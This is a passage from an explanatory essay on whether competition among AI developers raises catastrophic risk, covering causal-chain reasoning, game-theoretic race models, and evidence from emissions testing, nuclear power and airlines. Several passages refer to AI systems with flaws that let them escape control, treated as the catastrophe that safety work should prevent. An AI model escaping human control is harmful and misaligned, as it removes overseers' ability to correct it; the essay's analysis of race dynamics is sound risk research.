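Uncertainty about the links also makes it unclear whether competition raises or lowers the risk. If the harmful route adds anything from 0.015 to 3.84 points, subtracting 0.30 gives a net effect between −0.285 and +3.54 points.

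Chains that suggest a condition reduces risk can fail in the same way. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but the boulder did not cause his survival, because it also created the danger. Likewise, competition might lead to an alarming accident, and the accident to stricter safety laws that reduce the risk, but it would not follow that competition had made anyone safer.

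Offsetting paths can also mislead people who look only at overall correlations. If a harmful and a helpful route cancelled exactly, risk would be the same at every level of competition, and a study would find no correlation between them. Methods for inferring causes from data often assume that exact cancellation does not happen (the faithfulness assumption). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a biological counterexample in which one gene produces a protein while suppressing another gene that produces the same protein, so the amount of protein does not depend on whether the first gene is active. A finding of no overall effect is therefore weak evidence against any particular route.

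### Stages that are too broad

A chain can also break when A affects one aspect of B but a different aspect of B causes C. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites the right hand of a right-handed terrorist, who therefore presses the detonator with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite causes him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand causes the explosion. But the bite does not cause the explosion, because it changes only which hand he uses.

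The label "too little safety work" can hide the same problem. Imagine 100 AI companies under intense competition and 100 under little competition. In each group, 30 companies fail to look for the kind of flaw that could let a system escape control. Under intense competition, another 40 look for such flaws but skip routine tests for ordinary product faults. Half of the companies that don't look for escape flaws release a dangerously flawed system, as do one in ten of all the other companies.

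Both links appear to hold. Of the 100 companies under intense competition, 70 do too little safety work, compared with 30 of the 100 others, a risk difference of 0.4. Across both groups, 34 of the 100 companies that do too little safety work release a dangerous system, compared with 10 of the 100 that do enough, a risk difference of 0.24. The product rule predicts 9.6 extra dangerous releases per 100 companies. But each group has 22 dangerous releases, so the actual difference is zero, because competition affected only the routine tests.

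Screening off fails here, and the equation with K₁ and K₂ measures by how much. Among companies with too little safety work, dangerous releases are less common under intense competition (19 of 70) than under little competition (15 of 30), because many of those under intense competition skipped only the routine tests. K₁ is therefore −0.096, which exactly cancels the product.

A chain can also fail because its links hold in different settings. Competition might reduce testing mainly at small companies, while only the largest companies build systems that could escape control. *Com²* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense reasoning for language models, calls this mismatch "scene drift". It also describes a "threshold effect", in which A changes B too little for B to cause C. For example, competition might shorten testing by a week, but only a cut of several months would let a dangerous flaw through.

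Dividing a broad stage into narrower ones can solve the problem. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show this with haemophilia in the British royal family. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had the disease, his daughter Alice carried the gene, and her son Rupert had the disease. Knowing only whether Alice was a carrier does not screen off Leopold from Rupert, because "not a carrier" covers both a woman without the gene and a woman with the disease, whose sons would all have it. Screening off holds once these two cases are separate categories. The equivalent in safety work is to record separately which tests companies skip, but each category then needs its own evidence.

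### Confounding

A confounder is a third condition that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm often follows. A storm is therefore more likely when the mercury falls, but holding the mercury up would not prevent the storm.

Rapid technical progress could confound link 1. It attracts rivals and investors, which makes competition fiercer. It could also lead to thin testing, because new abilities appear faster than testers can work out how to check them. Suppose that a researcher studies 200 product releases, half of them in fast-moving fields and half in slow-moving ones, and counts how many had thin testing:

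| | Fierce competition | Little competition |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Slow progress | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All releases | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In this example, thin testing is twice as common under fierce competition across all releases, a difference of 30 percentage points. But it occurs in 70 per cent of releases in fast-moving fields and 20 per cent in slow-moving fields, whatever the level of competition. The whole difference therefore comes from the pace of progress, and competition has no effect.

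The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to separate what people observe from what would happen if they intervened. He represents the causes in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to their starting point. Here, one arrow runs from progress to competition and another from progress to testing. An intervention sets competition at a chosen level whatever the pace of progress, so the analyst deletes the arrow from progress to competition and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Pearl writes the resulting probability with the word "do":

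P(thin testing | do(fierce competition)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The two halves are the shares of fast-moving and slow-moving fields. The calculation for little competition also gives 0.45, so the causal risk difference is zero. The product rule gives the effect of changing competition only if every value in it is a causal risk difference. Using the observed 0.3 for link 1 would give a positive total even though the chain carries no effect.

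Confounders can also hide a real effect or reverse it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss 700 operations for kidney stones. Removing stones through a tube succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, and open surgery in 78 per cent. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93 per cent to 87) and large ones (73 per cent to 69). The tube method had a higher overall success rate because surgeons used it more often on small stones, which are easier to remove. Similarly, wealthy companies might face the fiercest competition and also have the largest safety teams, which could make competition look harmless when it is not.

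Researchers should hold the pace of progress fixed when they compare companies, but let safety work vary. If competition does harm by reducing safety work, comparing only companies that do equal amounts of it would remove the effect under study. This advice depends on competition not affecting the pace of progress.

### Feedback

Competition probably speeds up technical progress, and progress may then attract more competitors. An acyclic graph cannot contain this loop, so the usual solution is to give each variable a date. Competition in 2027 affects progress in 2028, which affects competition in 2029, and no arrow points backwards in time.

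Unrolling the loop also shows how it changes the size of an effect. Suppose that a government subsidy raises competition by 10 points on some scale, and that each round of the loop adds half as much as the round before. The total increase is 10 points after the first round, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it approaches 20. If each round instead added 10% more than the round before, the total would go from 10 to 21 to 33.1 and keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Feedback can also dampen a change. If accidents led regulators to reverse half of each change in the next round, the total increase would eventually settle at about 6.7 points. An estimate based only on the first round would be 10 points in all three cases, which is half the eventual increase in the first case and about 50% too high in the last.

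Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI regulation often overlooks how companies respond to rules. A company may move an activity to a less regulated area, for instance, so a rule may shift harm without reducing it. His argument relies mainly on general theory about complex systems and does not establish how much harm shifts in practice. He recommends using causal models and simulations to explore companies' possible reactions before a rule takes effect.

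### Joint causes

Several arrows in a graph can point to the same stage, and the strength of one may depend on the others. If a regulator blocks nine out of ten of the dangerous releases that result from too little safety work, link 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The effect of the whole chain then falls from 0.24 to 0.024 percentage points, even though competition and safety work are unchanged. A single value for link 2 is therefore an average over places with strong and weak regulation, and may be inaccurate for both.

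When several causes are jointly necessary, each is responsible for the whole risk by Ord's measure, so the shares of three such causes add to 300 per cent. When causes can replace one another, their shares can add to zero. Hitchcock describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while his supervisor stands ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. Removing only the trainee's shot or only the supervisor would not have saved the victim. Similarly, if two developers are each about to release an equally dangerous system, stopping only one may not reduce the risk, while stopping both would remove it. A claim that competition accounts for 60 per cent of a risk and weak regulation for the other 40 therefore depends on a rule for dividing joint effects, which the analyst has to choose because the probabilities do not determine it.

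## Game-theoretic models of competition and safety

Link 1 of the example chain is the claim that competition makes developers do less safety work. The theoretical case for it comes mainly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A modeller specifies the players, their options and how much each player values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In most models of AI races, the players end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe this as a collective action problem between companies. Modellers disagree about whether more rivals, more information or safer technology would make the problem worse.

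### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference. Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

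- its own success is worth 1;
- a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it;
- a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with neglecting safety. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins. When µ is 5, a weak team cannot catch a strong one even by dropping every precaution.

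Armstrong and colleagues use two teams and an enmity of 1 in their graphs. With those values and µ set at 1, suppose that both teams start with a safety level of 0.8 and that neither knows its own or the other's capability. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of disaster is now 1 percentage point higher, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

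Both teams are worse off as a result. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and no win would end in disaster, so each could expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects only 0.25 because half of its wins end in disaster.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues solve three cases for n teams, with 1 as the maximum safety level in each:

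- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability. Every team chooses s = µ ÷ (e × n).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The winner's safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second-best team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

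Averaging the winner's risk over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. With µ at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, and so does ignorance of the teams' capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has no special reason to hurry. At the lower enmity in the table, however, public information is safer than private information, so knowing more is not always worse.

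Additional teams raise the risk in all the cases shown. Without information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals wins less often, so its own safety cuts harm it less often. With private information, however, extra teams lower the risk when capability matters enough. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

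These results depend on the assumption that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The model also sets the probability of disaster equal to the shortfall in safety, which assumes links 2, 3 and 4 hold. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, so competition accounts for all the risk in the table, but only because the model leaves out every other reason for neglecting safety.

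### When regulation helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers earn income in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers save that cost and move faster, but a setback may wipe out their earnings, and they lose a round's income if caught. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers tend to imitate whoever earns more.

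Suppose the prize is large and close, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and those who are always unsafe have a 60 per cent chance of a setback that wipes out their earnings. If two safe developers racing each other earn an average of 1 each, two unsafe developers earn only 0.6 each, because they finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their earnings 40 per cent of the time. An unsafe developer racing a safe one, however, takes the whole prize and earns an average of 1.2. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads, although everyone would earn more if everyone were safe.

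The result changes with the probability of a setback. At this speed, Han and colleagues find three zones:

| Chance of a setback | What developers end up doing | What would earn them most together | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |

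If s now stands for the speed of unsafe development, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). With more than two developers, the middle zone grows and the highest zone disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more. Developers then tend to act safely even in some cases where taking risks would earn them more, and stricter monitoring can reduce their total earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know how close the prize is before deciding what to enforce.

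Han and colleagues' finding that regulation can do harm depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average earnings. A 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings may be acceptable if the alternative is much slower development, but not if the setback could kill people outside the race. They also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other developers, and their results for a nearby prize held, but this version still leaves out harm to the rest of humanity. If the setback were an existential catastrophe, enforcing safety would be worthwhile at probabilities far below 33 per cent.

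### Safer technology and knowledge of rivals

A discovery that makes a technology safer can increase the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) shows how this could happen in a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one that is behind may catch up. In every period, each state can wait and learn more, or use the technology. If it uses the technology, it chooses between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster would harm both states.

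Suppose, with invented numbers, that the powerful version of a technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version 2 per cent, and that a state uses the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful version to 8 per cent. If that persuades the state to switch, the risk rises from 2 to 8 per cent. Switching in response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation. If the researchers had reduced the danger to 1 per cent, the risk would have fallen despite the switch. Stafford and colleagues find that once a technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk, and that improvements are more likely to reduce it when enmity is high, because hostile states need less encouragement to use the powerful version.

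The effect of the gap between the states depends on their enmity. With moderate enmity, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. With high enmity, a capable state that is slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe version, and the danger falls once it catches up. Greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. These conclusions assume that states can trade safety for power and that both would suffer from a disaster. The argument about risk compensation also assumes that states notice and respond to safety improvements.

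*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also examines how rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects risk. Revealing capabilities can make a race less dangerous if the players learn that they are far apart, since the weaker one may stop competing, but more dangerous if they learn that they are close. The paper finds that public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reports that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions.

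In these models, the effect of sharing depends on what developers share, so the models don't justify keeping everything secret. A safer method, a capability score and an unrelated technical discovery change the incentives in different ways. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leading state gives its rival other technical discoveries in exchange for a promise not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because both sides do better by keeping to it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, the gap between the two states determines whether they can avoid a race.

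### Two rivals or many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that going from one developer to two creates the danger, but that adding more developers can reduce it.

In Polborn's model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more effective, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The risk therefore depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions, even if that developer doesn't win. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth π. Polborn sets π at 0.1 in his example, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad for a developer as winning is good.

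A number α (alpha) measures how decisive the race is. When α is 3, a developer whose technology is 10 per cent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time. When α is 30, it wins 95 per cent of the time. If the risk grows in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, the chance of catastrophe with N developers is:

Risk = 1 ÷ [1 + (N² ÷ (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) ÷ (απ)]

| Developers | Less decisive race (α = 3) | Very decisive race (α = 30) |
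|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide whether a developer wins, so developers gain less by loosening restrictions. The main deterrent, a developer's own destruction, is equally strong however many others die with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless team causes a disaster only if it wins, so each team risks less by being careless as the number of teams grows. The two models therefore give different results for how extra rivals affect risk, largely because they make different assumptions about whose AI can cause the disaster.

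The reassuring part of Polborn's result has two limits. First, the figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which all developers remove every restriction, since none can make the world safer by holding back alone. Polborn relies on an earlier argument that players would settle on the best equilibrium, but distrustful rivals might not. Second, the result applies to developers who are equally keen to win. The keenest developer determines how safe the safest equilibrium can be, so if a third developer with a π of 0.3 joined the first two in the less decisive race, the risk would rise from 6.7 to 15 per cent.

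A year later, Polborn, working with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms racing to build AGI divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's resources are fixed and more firms share them, each firm devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

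In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they continue to race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down. Even a new entrant can make the race safer if it is a cautious public project.

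### Why competition might improve safety

In the race models, safety only slows a developer down. But safety can also help a company compete, because customers may prefer a reliable system and may leave if a product leaks their data or gives dangerous advice.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much customers' demand for reliability could matter. In the worked case with two teams, the risk of disaster was 50 per cent. If customers reward reliability enough to restore a quarter of the speed lost to safety, the risk falls to 33 per cent. If the reward restores half, the risk falls to zero, even though safety still slows the teams down.

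Competition for customers encourages only the kinds of safety that customers can see and value. A business can notice that an AI system makes mistakes in its accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether the system would escape control in some rare situation. Competition might therefore improve routine testing without leading to more work on the flaws that matter for link 3, and it could even draw staff away from that work.

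Liability can also discourage carelessness. If a team in the same worked case had to pay a penalty worth half the prize for causing a disaster, the risk would fall from 50 to 17 per cent. In *Industry Self-governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer model companies whose products can help people make either civilian goods or weapons of mass destruction. These companies have a reason to take care because a disaster would expose them to legal liability and possibly to a regulatory backlash that could destroy the market for their products.

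But liability works poorly for the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and there would be no courts after human extinction. Liability could still reduce existential risk indirectly if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent catastrophes. The threat of a backlash has a different weakness. Regulation would affect the whole industry, so each company would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

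*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites 2005 research by Philippe Aghion and co-authors that describes an inverted-U relation, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. If better safety methods are innovations that companies can sell, moderate competition might produce more of them than monopoly would. But the relation concerns innovation in general, and companies may innovate mainly by making AI more capable. In that case, more innovation could leave less time to make each system safe.

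### What decides the direction of the effect

A mathematical proof can't show that a model's assumptions describe the AI industry. Polborn's model and the one he built with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda give opposite answers about the effect of extra rivals, and both can be mathematically correct because their assumptions differ. Deciding which is closer to reality requires evidence about the industry, such as how much safety work delays a release, how much a short lead is worth and whether a losing developer's system could still cause a catastrophe. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because such data were scarce. The models also treat each company or state as a single player that consistently pursues its own interests, and Fernández Domingos and Han have since tested how people behave in a simple race of this kind.

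Greater hostility between rivals, or a larger advantage from being slightly ahead, usually raises the risk in these models, even when other assumptions change. The effect of the number of rivals is less consistent. The agreement on hostility and advantage gives some support to link 1, but less than the number of models would suggest, because nearly all of them assume that safety and speed conflict.

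| Effect on risk | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | More teams join, none knows any team's capability, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Raises it | More firms share a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| Raises it | A small lead becomes more decisive | Polborn and, in most cases, Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Lowers it | More than two developers compete, any of them could cause the disaster, newcomers are no keener to win, and all settle on the safest equilibrium | Polborn |
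| Lowers it | The new competitor is a public project that puts safety first | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| Lowers it | Customers can recognise safer systems and choose them | Economic reasoning about reliability |
| Does not change it | No team knows any team's capability, and capability matters so much that all choose complete safety even with another rival | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Does not change it | A small lead is so decisive that developers have already removed every restriction and would do so with more rivals | Polborn |

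## Experiments and comparisons from other industries

Link 1 of the example chain, from competition to too little safety work, can be observed as well as modelled, because companies in many industries have rivals and take precautions. A good test compares similar people or firms under different amounts of competitive pressure. Such tests have had mixed results, partly because industries differ in what customers want, who suffers from an accident and whether anyone checks their precautions.

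### Behaviour in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned an idealised AI race into an online game and paid people to play it. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

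Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Those who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and those who had played it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

These rules strongly rewarded a small amount of risk-taking. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, runs a 10 per cent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. If both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 points.

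Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a participant's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time on average.

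Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, where the figure was 64 per cent. People may therefore have responded to a very low risk, but the researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69 per cent of the added group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

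The study's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance and so is more likely to pick up coincidences. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their clearest pattern is that people played Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In the two most complete models, the coefficients for the rival's last move are 0.64 and 0.61, which means that the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 and 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A participant with a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a chance of about 65 per cent after an Unsafe one. These figures are for participants who had just played Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average.

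The strength of the pattern depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a model for studying attitudes to risk. In that model, the coefficient was only 0.28, which corresponds to an increase in the odds of about a third, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Unlike the other models, this one allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout the race.

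The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. The two most complete models differ only in whether they include the participant's choice in the first round. In the model that includes it, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step that a participant was ahead, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the model that leaves it out, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). Both results apply only when both players had just played Safe. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe again were slightly higher the further ahead the participant was.

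The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. People might have played Unsafe often even without a rival, since it paid more in every round. They might also have copied a rival's Unsafe move out of a habit of reciprocating, which is common in repeated games that involve no race. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but testing that advice would require a comparison group, such as one in which the two players always shared the prize equally.

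### Contests with different prizes

Other laboratory experiments come closer to link 1 because they change the contest itself. In a short review of these experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take greater risks when doing so improves their rank, when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes more of the reward.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. A contestant can take a certain 50 points or gamble on an equal chance of 30 or 60. The gamble is worth 45 points on average, so anyone who earns money for each point should take the certain 50. But if only the higher scorer earns anything and the rival has 55 points, the certain 50 always loses and the gamble wins half the time. If the rival has 45 points, the certain 50 always wins. In this example, competition gives a contestant who is behind a reason to gamble and one who is ahead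 a reason to be cautious.

According to the same review, the effect of competition on risk-taking varies across experiments, depending on the rules of the contest, the participants' gender and whether they have won or lost before. Few of the experiments resemble technological development, in which risky steps bring the finish closer and their dangers build up over time. The review mentions one repeated patent-race experiment (Zizzo 2002) as a partial exception. Laboratory contestants also usually gamble with their own small winnings, so their choices are weak evidence about how a company would treat a danger to other people.

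### When customers want leniency

In vehicle inspection, customers may prefer poor safety work, because a driver wants a pass and the harm from a polluting car falls mostly on other people. New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions, and it fixes the price of the test. Since these businesses cannot charge less than their competitors, they can compete by passing more cars.

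*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million computer-based car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. A station's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage raised the figure to 0.09. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, even the smaller figure implies that, for each additional competitor, stations passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor made roughly three times as much difference as the average.

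Bennett and colleagues did not observe anyone cheating, and crowded districts may differ from quiet ones in ways the data do not record. They therefore looked at cases where competition should matter less. In the sample, 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to take their business elsewhere.

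Another comparison uses a testing rule that was stricter for newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, and the car has to travel some distance before they are ready again. The rules allowed two unready indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so erased codes were harder to hide in the newer cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the pass rate of the newer ones. This comparison is not decisive, because older cars also fail more often, which creates more opportunities for leniency of any kind, but together with the others it makes cheating the most likely explanation.

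New stations reacted to each additional competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. About three-quarters of new stations closed within two years. They had few regular customers and couldn't offer discounts to attract more because the price was fixed.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the stations, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations facing more competition still tested more leniently, so having an inspector is not enough if few offenders are caught or the gain from cheating is large. Stricter rules may not be enough either. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars that should then have been at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect.

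Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating by car makers where competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by each maker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from. They used emissions data from outside the laboratory, where Volkswagen's cars could not recognise a test. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for the ratings and prefer high ones, much as drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests.

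### When an accident costs the firm money

The result was different in nuclear power. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

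Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, using difference-in-differences. For example, if accidents had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the plants that were sold and from 10 to 8 at the others, the fall of 2 at the others would measure the effect of nationwide improvements, such as better equipment, and only the additional fall of 2 at the sold plants would be attributed to the sales. This works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

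Safety did not get worse at the plants with new owners and may have improved. Hausman reports that these plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less exposure of workers to radiation and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The plants also produced considerably more electricity after the sales, which could have been expected to lead to more unsafe events.

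Hausman's explanation is that an accident became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so in a competitive market the owner loses a large profit every day it is shut down. The new owners therefore had a strong reason to maintain their plants well. The utilities had less to lose because their regulated prices covered their costs.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) casts doubt on the improvement. It corrected several problems with the data and methods in research on initiating events and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. These results weaken the claim that competition made reactors safer, but they don't support the claim that it made them less safe. The 2019 study also covers only one of Hausman's measures.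 Neither study can fully separate the effect of competition from that of new management, because the sales changed the owner and the pricing system at about the same time.

Neither study measures the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with the smaller events in the data, which seems reasonable but is impossible to confirm with so few major accidents. She argues that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, a fault that did not interrupt production might cost the owner nothing until it caused a disaster, and limited liability would then spare the owner part of the cost. She adds that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure has fewer future profits to protect and might skip repairs.

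Some separate evidence suggests that a regulator's scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper on American reactor licensing, finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review reported fewer safety events once running. The result holds after many adjustments for other differences between reactors, but it is still a correlation. Longer reviews may have uncovered more faults, or the reactors may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

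### When money is short

Competition might also reduce safety by lowering companies' profits. An airline that is losing money may postpone maintenance, keep old aircraft or employ less experienced staff. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested the second step, from low profits to accidents, with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986.

Rose used each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) to predict its accidents in the following year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error was wide enough to just include no effect. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which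 makes it less likely that the pattern arose because good managers are good at both profits and safety. Rose also cites Evans's 1989 study of 105 airlines, which reached almost the same estimate with less precision.

The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow when profits fall, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a similar pattern. For the small airlines, each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, whereas the most profitable of the large airlines reported more. But incident reports are less reliable than accident records, because a careful airline may report problems that a careless one leaves out.

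In a later study, Madsen, of Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found that airlines were safest when their profits were much higher or much lower than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which profits missed or exceeded the airline's goal, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely when profits were close to the target, where a small saving might be enough to reach it. If this is right, a company in serious financial trouble may be more careful than one that is almost meeting its goals, contrary to a simple reading of Rose's results.

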